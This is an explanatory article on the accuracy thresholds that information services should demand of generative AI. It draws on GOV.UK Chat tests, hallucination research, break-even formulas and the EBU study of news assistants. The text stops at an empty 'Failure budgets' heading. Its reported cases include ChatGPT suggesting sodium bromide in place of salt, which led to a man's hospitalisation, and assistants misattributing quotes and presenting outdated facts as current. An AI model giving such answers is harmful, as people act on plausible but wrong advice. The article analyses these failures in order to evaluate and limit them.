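# How accurate a generative AI tool must be before an information service deploys it

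## What a correctness threshold is

A correctness threshold is the minimum correctness that the operator of an information service requires of generative AI, software that composes new text in reply to a request. Search engines, news publishers, courts and government websites now use generative AI to answer questions, and some of the answers are wrong. The operator has to decide how much error to accept, both when considering whether to deploy the system and each time a user asks something that the system may get wrong.

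A test of GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, shows the difficulty. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for people on low incomes, described the test in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The testers wrote that they had a pension of £33,000 and asked whether they had to give back their winter fuel payment, a heating subsidy. The chatbot answered no. That is right if the pension is the person's only income, but someone whose total taxable income is above £35,000 may have to give the payment back. The chatbot also suggested checking the threshold and linked to the correct guidance, so its answer would mislead only a reader who stopped at the first line.

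Whether the heating answer counts as an error depends on the standard. In the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), assessors rate an answer accurate only if it meets all the standards of published government content. The heating answer would probably fail that test, though a more lenient assessor might pass it. An error rate, the share of the answers given that are wrong, therefore means little without a stated standard.

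### How a system produces an answer

A chatbot of this kind runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next word. To answer a question, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. No step in this process checks whether a sentence is true, but the sentences are often true because the training text contains a lot of information about the world.

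In retrieval, the system searches a chosen collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and passes them to the model, which uses them to write its answer. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes such a design, and LITRG puts the collection at over 80,000 pages of official guidance. Retrieval gives the model access to facts newer than its training text. It also lets a reader check the answer's groundedness, meaning whether the cited source supports it. A grounded answer can still be wrong if it faithfully summarizes an outdated page.

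OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines a hallucination as a plausible but false statement that a language model generates. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The heating answer had a different fault. Its first line stated a real rule but left out a condition. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* describes the same pattern, in which an answer can state a general rule correctly but be unsafe to act on because it omits the exception that changes its meaning. A tool that rarely hallucinates can therefore still have a high error rate.

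### Why errors do not fall to zero

Some facts are too rare in the training text for a model to learn. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues worked out how much error this causes. They began with a task easier than writing, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can be used for this by counting a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. They proved that the rate at which a model generates errors is at least roughly twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements in this way. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, which make valid spellings easy to classify. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't learned a person's birthday has trouble telling the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

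For arbitrary facts like these the proof gives a floor:

hallucination rate ≳ share of training facts that appear exactly once

If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model can be expected to hallucinate on at least about a fifth of birthdays, even if the text contains no falsehoods. When many of the facts in a sample appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. This way of estimating how much is missing goes back to Alan Turing. Country capitals appear often, and models seldom get them wrong.

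The floor applies only to a model working from memory straight after its first stage of training. Later training and retrieval both lower the rate, so the theorem sets no minimum for a finished service. It does explain why models are still weakest on obscure details. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, the most accurate model answered 68% of the questions correctly. The testers had removed questions that models found too easy, so this figure is a poor guide to accuracy on everyday questions.

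Other questions have no answer that the system could find, because nobody has published the birthday or because the question contains a mistake. When the consumer group Which? put 40 common questions to six AI tools in September 2025, one of them asked how to invest a "£25,000 annual ISA allowance", a deliberately wrong figure for a British tax-free savings account. According to MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?*, ChatGPT and Copilot both missed the error. The heating question is similarly flawed, since it gives the person's pension but not the rest of their income. Any model that answered yes or no would be guessing, and it would do better to ask for the missing information. The Government Digital Service had already made its chatbot able to ask users clarifying questions before LITRG ran its test, but the chatbot answered this question outright.

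Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online and got misinformation back, both before and after it had published corrections. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the replies to 22 of the questions. Many replies were accurate, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave the rules of one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. The Open Data Institute found the second kind of error when the model Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available.

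OpenAI counters that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain, or decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. A later model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. Its share of correct answers was two percentage points lower than o4-mini's, and its share of wrong answers was about two thirds lower. The questions were hard for both models, though, and more than half of the answers gpt-5-thinking-mini gave were still wrong.

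Models have since become much better at declining. On the Artificial Analysis test, Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it did not answer correctly; it declined or partly answered the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, which suggests that knowing many facts and declining at the right moment are separate abilities. Declining also depends on the system detecting uncertainty, and it may detect none when it has retrieved a clear, official-looking but outdated page.

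### The release threshold and the answer threshold

The release threshold is the accuracy a whole system must reach before its operator puts it into use. The answer threshold applies to one question at a time. The system should answer if its probability of being right is above this threshold, and otherwise decline.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 questions. The system has a 98% chance of being right on each of 700 questions, an 80% chance on each of another 200, and a 40% chance on each of the remaining 100. The operator has set a release threshold of 95%, meaning at least 95% of the answers the system gives must be right.

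| Answer threshold | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 886 | 114 | 88.6% |
| 75% | 900 | 846 | 54 | 94.0% |
| 90% | 700 | 686 | 14 | 98.0% |

With an answer threshold of 75%, 94% of the answers are right, because 75% is the minimum confidence for giving an answer and most answers are well above it. That is still below the release threshold. Raising the answer threshold to 90% brings the system above the release threshold without any improvement in the model, but 300 people now get no answer, and 160 of them would have received a correct one at the lower setting. These figures also hold only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the answers it rates at 98% are right only 85% of the time, the last row of the table is wrong.

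GOV.UK Chat has faced both decisions. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reported that answers fell short of the accuracy that a site like GOV.UK demands, so the system did not meet the release threshold. The developers opened access more widely in 2026, after accuracy had reached 90%, though the threshold need not have been 90%. Separately, the chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope.

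Kalai and colleagues use "correctness threshold" only for the answer threshold, which they derive from the penalty for a wrong answer. In their sense, a 75% threshold is how confident a system must be before it answers, but it could be misread as permission for an operator to release a tool that is wrong a quarter of the time.

### Four positions on how much error to accept

Stacey Marz, the administrative director of the Alaska Court System, wants near-perfect accuracy from a chatbot for people settling a dead relative's estate. NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026) quotes Marz as saying "we need to be 100% accurate". Marz argued that people will act on what they read, and that a wrong or incomplete answer could do great damage to a person, a family or an estate. The argument is stronger when the answer comes from an institution that people have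 good reason to trust. In its first experiment, the Government Digital Service found that some users dismissed the risk of inaccuracy because of the credibility of the GOV.UK name. Such users are unlikely to check the answers, and a printed warning may not change their minds.

No system or human adviser is right 100% of the time. Requiring 100% accuracy is easier to defend if it means near-perfect accuracy on the questions that the system agrees to answer. An operator can get closer to that by narrowing the subject and letting the system decline questions freely. Alaska did release its chatbot in January 2026, according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers.

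A second camp would ask only that the tool beat the baseline, which is the error rate of whatever people would use without it. Without a chatbot, people ring a helpline, search the web, ask a relative or give up. If those routes mislead them more often than the chatbot would, delaying it does harm that will not show up in tests of the chatbot. Ian Murray, then the UK minister for digital government, took this line when he told *The Times* that GOV.UK Chat was "much more accurate than the human context", a remark quoted in a Public Sector Network article. The article recommends comparing the service rather than the answer. The heating question shows why this matters, because an adviser on the telephone who hears about a £33,000 pension can ask about other income before replying.

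Software companies have long followed a different rule, which is to release a product early and improve it later. A spokesperson for *The Washington Post* defended the newspaper's AI-generated podcasts in these terms. *‘Iterate through’: Why The Washington Post launched an error-ridden AI product* (Tani, 2025) reports that the Post released the podcasts as a beta, a version still under test, although most of the scripts had failed its internal review. The best argument for this practice is that testers can try only the questions they think of, while the public asks others. Even a cautious operator accepts some of this. *GOV.UK Chat launches* (Government Digital Service, 2026) says that the chatbot first went to app users without publicity so that its developers could watch how people used it in real conditions. But the approach works only if someone notices the errors, which a pensioner who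 wrongly believes that no charge is due will not do, and if the operator can correct them before they do much harm.

Marz follows the release-early rule on other technology projects, putting out a minimum viable product and then enhancing it. The court chatbot was an exception because of the harm a mistake could do. That reasoning matches the fourth position, that tolerance should depend on the type of error and on the stakes. Severity is how much harm an error does if someone acts on it, and stakes are what the user stands to gain or lose by acting on the answer. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, inventing an expansion of an acronym does less harm than misstating how much weight an elevator can carry. Andrew Laughlin of Which?, quoted in MoneyWeek, was likewise most worried about inaccurate answers to financial and legal queries. Which?'s *Can you trust AI?* had found the same tools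 very useful for basic research.

Information professionals were already having this argument in 2023. *When is good enough enough?*, a column published that year in the knowledge management trade magazine KMWorld, says law firms need sources as close to 100% accurate as possible. In customer service, it says, 95% accuracy would be a massive improvement on the chatbots of the day, while marketing copy need not be fully accurate. These figures are untested impressions, and the one for customer service changes later in the column, where the columnist, an unhappy frequent flyer, would already be pleased with a chatbot that was right 80% of the time. Both customer service figures reflect a comparison with poor existing service, so for low-stakes uses the column ends up close to Murray's view.

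The column's percentages are less useful than its reason for tolerating mistakes in customer service, which is that a customer who gets a poor answer will take the matter to a human agent. On this reasoning, the service should judge the tool by its residual error, meaning the errors that remain after users or reviewers have checked. Residual error can be far smaller than the tool's own error rate. But the reasoning assumes that the customer can see the answer is wrong, as one can when a flight booking still does not work. It fails for the pensioner, who has a plausible answer and no reason to doubt it. A service that takes every kind of question through one text box also cannot easily apply a different standard to each, because it has to estimate the stakes from the wording. A short question about a heating payment does not show whether the person asking has other income or has already spent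 the money.

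## The accuracy at which a tool breaks even

Ian Murray wanted a chatbot judged against human advice, and Stacey Marz was concerned about the harm a wrong answer could do. A formula that accounts for both gives the accuracy at which a tool is worth as much as the alternative. Above that accuracy, the tool is worth using.

### Deriving the formula

Let a right answer be worth 1. A wrong answer costs L, meaning that it does as much harm as L right answers do good. V is the value per question of the baseline. All of these values are relative to getting no answer, which counts as 0. If the tool is right with probability p, the average value of its answers is

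p − (1 − p)L

The tool is worth using when this exceeds V. Multiplying out gives p + pL − L > V, and moving L to the other side gives p(1 + L) > L + V. The release threshold, written p*, is therefore

p* = (L + V) / (1 + L)

In the simplest case, people would otherwise get no answer, so V is 0 and the threshold depends only on L. The values of L in this table are invented, as are the numbers in the other worked examples unless a source is named.

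| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Release threshold (p*) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

With L = 4, a tool breaks even at 80% accuracy, because one wrong answer cancels four right ones. Near 100%, large disagreements about how harmful an error is produce only small differences in the threshold. Someone who asks for 99% instead of 90% is treating an error as eleven times as harmful. No finite value of L gives a threshold of 100%.

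Suppose that people would otherwise ring a helpline that is right 90% of the time, and that L is 4. The helpline is worth V = 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 per question, so the tool's threshold is (4 + 0.5) / 5 = 90%. The threshold equals the helpline's accuracy, and would for any L, as long as a wrong answer does the same harm whichever source gives it. If the tool's mistakes are harder to spot, so that L is 6 for the tool but still 4 for the helpline, the threshold rises to 6.5 / 7, or about 93%.

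A tool may also save time. If the saving is worth 0.1 per question, the break-even accuracy falls to (4 + 0.5 − 0.1) / 5 = 88%. In general, a saving of s lowers the threshold by s / (1 + L). With L = 99, the same saving would lower it by only a tenth of a percentage point, so saving time is a weak reason to accept more errors when the errors are very harmful.

Checking the answers has the opposite effect, since it takes time. Cook's *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost* recommends weighing the cost of errors against the cost of validation before using AI for a task. If a person reliably catches every error, L shrinks to the cost of redoing the work, and the tool can be wrong often and still break even. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) models a firm whose workers check everything the AI produces. In one of its numerical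 examples, checking takes half as long as doing the task by hand, and redoing a failed task takes 80% as long. Under the model's adoption rule, the firm then gains from using the AI on tasks within the workers' existing knowledge if the error rate is below (1 − 0.5) / 0.8, or 62.5%. This result does not apply to a member of the public who asks a chatbot about an inheritance, because they have no staff to check the answer.

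### Where the reasoning comes from

The formula comes from cost-sensitive decision theory, which covers choices where some mistakes cost more than others. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the rule for machine learning, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost, even if it is probably the wrong one. For example, a bank can reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Elkan assumes that approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount and approving an honest one earns 2% of it, while refusing a payment gains $20 if it is fraudulent and loses $20 if it is honest. The bank should then approve a $100 payment if it is at least 85% likely to be honest, but a $1,000 payment only if it is at least 96% likely to be. Elkan's rule applies to one case at a time, as an answer threshold does, while the release threshold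 uses the same arithmetic on the average over all questions.

Elkan also showed that changing the unit of cost leaves the best decision the same, so a right answer can count as 1, and L can include lost time or illness as well as money. But every cost must be measured from the same starting point. Elkan found a mistake of this kind in a widely used dataset on German loan applicants. Its cost table charged the bank 1 for turning away a good customer and nothing for turning away a bad one, though the bank's cash is the same in both cases. An operator would make a similar mistake by adding the lost benefit of a right answer to L. If the true L is 4, this double counting makes it 5 and raises the threshold from 80% to 83%.

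Medicine uses the same rule. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the example of a missed cancer that is four times as harmful as an unnecessary invasive procedure. The patient should have the procedure if the risk of cancer is above 1 / (4 + 1), or 20%. The doctor should therefore skip the procedure only when at least 80% sure that there is no cancer, which is the threshold for L = 4 in the table.

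### What each further gain in accuracy costs

An operator whose tool falls short can pay to improve it, and one whose tool passes may want to improve it anyway. The cost enters the formula as an amount k per question, added to V, because the tool now has to earn back what the operator spent on it:

p* = (L + V + k) / (1 + L)

The difficulty is that k rises with accuracy. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues assume that reducing the hallucination rate from a starting level h₀ to h costs

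K × (h₀/h − 1)

where K is a constant. Starting from 20%, the first halving costs K, the next costs 2K and the one after that 4K. The cost grows without limit as h approaches zero. Xu and colleagues chose this form to express their view that nobody can eliminate hallucinations, and did not estimate it from data.

The benefit does not grow in the same way, since each error avoided is worth 1 + L however few errors are left. Take a service that receives a million questions, with L = 4, a starting error rate of 20% and K equal to the value of 10,000 right answers. Cutting the rate to 2% costs 90,000 and is worth 900,000. Going on to 1% would cost another 100,000 and be worth only 50,000. The best place to stop is

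h = √(K × h₀ / (N(1 + L)))

where N is the number of questions, and here it comes to exactly 2%. With four million questions it would be 1%. With 10,000 questions no improvement would pay for itself, and the tool would stay at 80% accuracy, where it is worth no more than giving no answer. A small court and a national website may face equally serious questions, but the court has far fewer of them over which to spread the cost.

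The break-even accuracy depends on how steeply costs rise with accuracy, and the evidence on that is mixed. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022, described progress there as a "march of nines" in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that going from 99% to 99.9% takes as much work as going from 90% to 99%. The curve in Xu and colleagues' model is steeper, with the second step costing ten times as much as the first. But even if both steps take the same work, the second removes only a tenth as many errors, so each error avoided takes ten times as much work.

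In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) derived a curve shaped like Karpathy's from a theorem about memory. Suppose a system must distinguish a set of arbitrary facts from a much larger number of plausible falsehoods. If it must recognize every fact but may mistake a share ε of the falsehoods for facts, it needs log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. Each tenfold cut in ε therefore takes another 3.3 bits per fact. Guo and Li say that removing the last few errors would take a prohibitive amount of memory, and argue that training leaves those errors in place because it optimizes average performance.

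Measurements of models suggest a steeper curve for knowledge held in memory. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and scored whether the references were real and relevant. The largest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with only 32 indexed works. By their fitted curve, a model would have to be about 30 times as large to score 0.90 on the rare topic. Reaching 0.99 would take roughly another fortyfold increase, though that is far outside the range they measured.

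High accuracy may still be achievable. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that with enough good data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of hallucination can be negligible. The result holds whether or not anyone could realistically prepare such data, so it doesn't establish what that accuracy would cost. Retrieval is usually a cheaper way to improve accuracy than a larger model. Smith and colleagues recommend it, as do Guo and Li, because a system that can look up a fact does not have to store it. But GOV.UK Chat uses retrieval, and its answer about heating was still incomplete.

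### When nobody knows what an error costs

The most obvious objection is that L is a guess. The idea of scoring predictions by their profit and loss goes back to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* uses his formula but concedes that in most applications the profit and the loss are unknown and impossible to measure.

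Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, estimated the dollar cost of an error in medical diagnosis. They assumed that a doctor faces one malpractice suit per 100,000 diagnoses, that the average payout is $500,000, that two thirds of suits follow a genuine error, and that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. On these assumptions, 100,000 diagnoses produce 1,000 errors and about $333,000 in payouts for errors, or $333 per error. But there are also 1,500 errors for every justified lawsuit, and the estimate omits harm to patients who don't sue. It measures what an error costs the clinic, and the harm to patients could be many times larger.

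Zellinger and Thomson treat the result as rough and elsewhere give a range of $100 to $1,000. Suppose a person could settle the same question correctly for $20. The tool would then break even at 80% accuracy if an error costs $100, at 94% if it costs $333 and at 98% if it costs $1,000. So whether a tool that is 90% accurate should be released can depend on where in that range the cost of an error falls.

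L cancels out if the baseline's errors do the same harm as the tool's, and the operator then needs to know only which of the two is more accurate. Where L does matter, the operator can work out how large it would have to be to change the decision. GOV.UK Chat was right 90% of the time when its developers widened access. A tool with that accuracy is better than no answer as long as a wrong answer does less harm than nine right answers do good. People who could never agree on a value for L may still agree that it is below nine for a mistake about library opening hours and above nine for one that makes someone miss the deadline for contesting a will.

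Zellinger and Thomson recommend repeating the calculation over a range of prices. They found that the best choice often stays the same. On hard mathematics questions, models that reason at length before answering were generally the best choice when an error cost more than $10 and a minute's delay cost no more than $5. Medical researchers do something similar in decision curve analysis, which calculates the net benefit of a test at many thresholds. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* covers thresholds from 5% to 50%, and counts a classifier as useful at those where it beats both treating everybody and treating nobody.

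A chatbot should similarly be compared with both the baseline and no answer at all. With L = 4, a tool that is right 75% of the time is better than a baseline that is right 70% of the time, but both do more harm than good. People would be better off with neither if they could be persuaded to do without an answer.

The harm from an error also differs between users. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that patients and clinicians can have different thresholds for the same treatment. An operator who must set one threshold for everybody should use the average L, which can be much higher than the typical one. If L is 4 for nine users in ten and 99 for the tenth, the average is 13.5 and the threshold is 93%, compared with 80% for the typical user. Even the average L is too low if the tool makes more mistakes on the questions where mistakes do the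 most harm.

### Ruinous losses and hard ceilings

Average accuracy can also mislead. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares a model's knowledge to a bridge whose spans are alternately two metres and eight metres long. The average span is five metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average they experience is 6.8 metres. A user who can tolerate six metres would accept the bridge based on the five-metre average, when they should refuse it. Gans therefore recommends reporting the worst results for clusters of similar tasks alongside the mean. A mean would hide the gap between Smith and colleagues' two scores for the same model, 0.90 and 0.43.

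*Agentic Data Environments* (2026) argues that higher average reliability does not affect adoption while a catastrophe remains plausible. Its examples are AI agents that delete a company's database or leak its data. The benefits of using agents build up slowly, but these failures are sudden and hard to reverse. The claim is partly about how people react to a single conspicuous failure, and their reaction may be out of proportion to the risk.

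In principle, the formula can include disasters. If one wrong answer in 10,000 causes somebody to lose their home, and that does as much harm as 50,000 right answers do good, the average L rises from 4 to about 9 and the threshold from 80% to 90%. In practice, a test with a few hundred questions will probably miss that answer, so the operator will keep using 4. There is also a limit to what the calculation can justify, because saving 50,000 people a phone call each does not compensate the person who lost their home.

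The usual remedy is a hard ceiling, such as a rule that no more than one answer in 1,000 about legal deadlines may be wrong, however good the tool is at everything else. Setting a ceiling still involves putting a value on errors. Under the conditions assumed in Zellinger and Thomson's first theorem, every set of prices for errors corresponds to a set of ceilings that leads to the same choice of system, and vice versa. With no baseline, a ceiling of one in 1,000 amounts to setting L at 999. A ceiling does, however, prevent better answers about opening hours from making up for worse ones about deadlines.

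### Gains to some and harm to others

Trade-offs between people also raise a moral objection. If 1,000 people ask one question each and the tool is right 95% of the time for everyone, the 900 ordinary users, whose L is 4, gain 0.75 each on average, or 675 in total. The other 100, whose L is 99, lose 4 each on average, or 400 in total. The tool passes because the net gain is 275, but the people who lose get no share of it. An operator may not notice their loss, since Zellinger and Thomson define the price of an error as what the deploying organization would pay to avoid it.

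The averaging is easier to defend if the same people ask both small and large questions. Someone who consults the service for years, mostly about small matters and occasionally about a large one, could reasonably accept the trade-off. That defence fails if one group, such as people who cannot afford a lawyer, keeps bearing the losses.

Whether the tool harms a group also depends on what its members would have used otherwise. If the 100 high-stakes users had relied on a source that was right 90% of the time, they would have lost 9 each, so losing 4 each with the tool is an improvement. If they had gone to an adviser who is right 99% of the time, they would have broken even, so the tool harms them. A fairer ceiling would therefore require that no identifiable group does worse with the tool than without it.

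The operator could meet that requirement by sending the 100 to the adviser and keeping the tool for the other 900, which preserves the whole gain of 675. But if the operator cannot tell the two groups apart by their questions, the tool has to be 99% accurate for everyone. Until it is, the 900 go without answers that would have helped them.

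## Why some errors count for more than others

The break-even formula assigns the same harm, L, to every wrong answer, so a wrong closing time for a library counts as much as a wrong dose of a medicine. A tool that mostly gets closing times wrong can be safe to release at an accuracy that would be dangerously low for a tool that gets doses wrong. To choose a realistic L, an operator has to know which errors the tool makes and what happens after people read them.

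### Five kinds of error

The examples in this table come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study in which journalists checked four AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC.

| Kind of error | Example | How a reader could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | Perplexity quoted Birmingham City Council on a strike, in words that appear in none of the cited articles | Search for the quotation |
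| Outdated fact | ChatGPT named Francis as pope five weeks after his death | Find a recent source |
| Missing condition or exception | ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events, though researchers had been able to study only 29 | Read the source closely |
| Wrong attribution | ChatGPT credited Ukraine's president with a remark by one of the country's ministers | Open the cited article |
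| Opinion given as fact | Copilot presented a politician's praise of NATO as a plain statement | Open the cited interview |

Outdated facts are harder to catch than invented ones, which have the worst reputation. A suspicious reader can expose many invented facts with one search, but outdated facts often come with a genuine source. When the BBC asked Copilot about bird flu, the answer mentioned a vaccine trial under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. The answer was grounded in its source but nearly twenty years out of date.

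A summary can mislead readers by omitting a condition, even when every sentence in it is true. For example, climate change intensified 25 of the 29 weather disasters that researchers had enough information to study, or 86%. A summary that omits this condition and reports "25 of 219" could lead readers to think the share was 11%.

Wrong attribution harms whoever is named as well as the user. Gemini wrongly listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán, which could damage SVT's reputation for impartiality even if the reader learned something true about Hungary. The EBU cites BBC research in which 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors.

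Opinion presented as fact is hard to grade because someone has to decide which claims are settled. For example, Copilot told Radio-Canada that the United States' tariffs matched those of its trading partners. This was the White House's explanation, which several economists had rejected.

Other fields sort errors differently. In *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao responses to patient questions*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) classified the faults in answers about bruised lungs as omissions, hallucinations, output errors or outdated medical advice. They had no category for attribution errors, which probably matter less to a patient than to a broadcaster. Errors of the same kind can also differ in how much harm they do. An outdated answer about who is pope is embarrassing, but an outdated deadline for contesting a will can make someone lose an inheritance.

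### Noticing, acting and undoing

An error in an answer mostly harms the user through what the user does next. Its average cost is therefore roughly

cost = chance that the user acts on it × severity

An error is less likely to cause harm if users notice it, because they will then usually not act on it. The harm is also less severe if they can undo the result.

Suppose a chatbot sometimes gives ten times the correct dose of a painkiller. This error has a severity of 500, but the dose looks so odd that only 2% of readers act on it, so the average harm is 10. Suppose the chatbot also leaves a condition out of an answer about benefits. That error has a severity of only 40, but 75% of readers act on the answer because nothing about it looks odd, so the average harm is 30, three times that of the dosing error.

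Users probably miss many errors that they could find. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, so most would not see when a cited article does not support the answer. In the BBC's research, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trust AI to summarize information accurately. The assistants do little to discourage this trust, since they refused only 17 of the 3,113 questions in the EBU study.

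Two of the study's errors about the law show why it matters whether a user can undo the result. Gemini answered that buying disposable vapes would become illegal in Britain, but the new law banned selling and supplying them. Someone who believed this might stop buying vapes a little early. Perplexity answered that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law neither prohibits nor permits it. A couple who gave up on having a child because of that answer might not learn the truth until it was too late to have one.

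*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride. He ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months, then arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3, and he stayed for three weeks. He had studied nutrition at college but did not notice the error.

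That case came to light because doctors treated him. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that most harm of this kind stays hidden, because no record of it exists outside the platform and users have no channel for reporting it. If so, an operator who estimates severity from complaints will underestimate it, most of all for the errors that users are least able to recognize.

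### Adding error types to the formula

With several kinds of error, the average value of an answer becomes

p − (q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + …)

where p is the share of answers that are right, q₁ is the share containing the first kind of error, c₁ is what that error costs, and so on. As before, the tool is worth using if the result exceeds V, the value of what people would use otherwise. Here are two invented tools, for people who would otherwise get no answer:

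| | Right | Mild errors (cost 1) | Severe errors (cost 100) | Value per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 95% | 4% | 1% | 0.95 − 0.04 − 1.00 = −0.09 |
| Tool B | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.90 − 0.099 − 0.10 ≈ 0.70 |

Tool A makes half as many errors as Tool B but does more harm than good, while Tool B is clearly worth using. If A's developers corrected every mild error, it would be right 99% of the time, but its value would still be −0.01 per answer. If they instead turned half of its severe errors into right answers, its accuracy would rise only to 95.5%, but its value would rise to about 0.42. A team that measures only accuracy would choose the first change, even though the tool would still do more harm than good.

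The two tools also have different release thresholds. A's errors have an average weight of 20.8, so it breaks even at 95.4% accuracy. B's have an average weight of about 2, which puts its threshold at 67%. To set a sensible release threshold for a subject, an operator therefore needs to know what mixture of errors the tool makes.

Tool B is better whenever a severe error is given a weight above about 12, so ranking the tools does not require an exact weight. The ranking also depends on how often each tool makes severe errors, which a small test may not reveal.

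### What the news study counted

For the EBU study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, evaluated more than 3,000 responses from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They collected the responses in late May and early June 2025. The main results cover 2,709 responses to 30 core questions, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?". Journalists rated each response on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues.

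Reviewers found an issue of some kind in 81% of responses and a significant issue in 45%. In 31%, the sourcing had a serious problem: the cited source did not support the answer, there was no source, or nobody could verify what the answer said about its sources. Major accuracy problems affected 20%, and 6% had significant problems distinguishing opinion from fact. An operator could therefore accept 19%, 55% or 80% of the same responses, depending on whether it rejects those with any issue, a significant issue or a major inaccuracy.

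The choice also changes which assistant looks worst:

| Share with a significant issue | Any type | Sourcing | Accuracy | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 18–22% | about 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18–22% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 18–22% | about 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 18–22% | about 10% |

Gemini did far worse than the other three tools overall, almost entirely because of its sourcing. All four were nearly level on accuracy. Copilot tied for the best result on sourcing but had the worst on context, probably because it gave the shortest answers, according to SVT. It also used the fewest quotations and had the lowest rate of significant problems with them, at 4% of the responses that contained quotations, compared with 20% for Gemini.

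A broadcaster worried about its reputation would avoid Gemini, which had 57 more sourcing problems per 100 responses than Copilot. Copilot had about 13 more context problems per 100, and for somebody deciding whether to claim a benefit, a missing condition may do much more harm than a bad link. The two assistants had similar accuracy, so a rough comparison can consider only sourcing and context. By that comparison, Copilot is worse if a missing piece of context does more than about four times as much harm as a sourcing problem.

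The wording of the broadcasters' questions may also partly explain Gemini's sourcing result. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Gemini often responded with phrases such as "according to CBC News" but linked to another outlet or to nothing, and the EBU suggests the instruction may have caused this. Someone who asked the same question without naming a broadcaster might have seen fewer false attributions.

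The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), blurred these distinctions. Its headline says that assistants misrepresent the news 45% of the time, but that figure includes responses whose only significant fault was a missing link, which is a real fault in a news service but does not misrepresent anything.

Results also varied by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of responses on whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of those on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The share of responses with major inaccuracies ranged from 8% at one broadcaster to 40% at another, although some of that gap may come from how strictly the journalists marked them.

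These figures describe assistants that their makers have since replaced. The free ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o at the time, and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. In the BBC's own tests, the share of responses with a significant issue had already fallen from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later, though major accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%. The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis, but it appears not to have published another round. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), an account of an EBU event that July, still gives the 2025 figures.

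### Failure budgets

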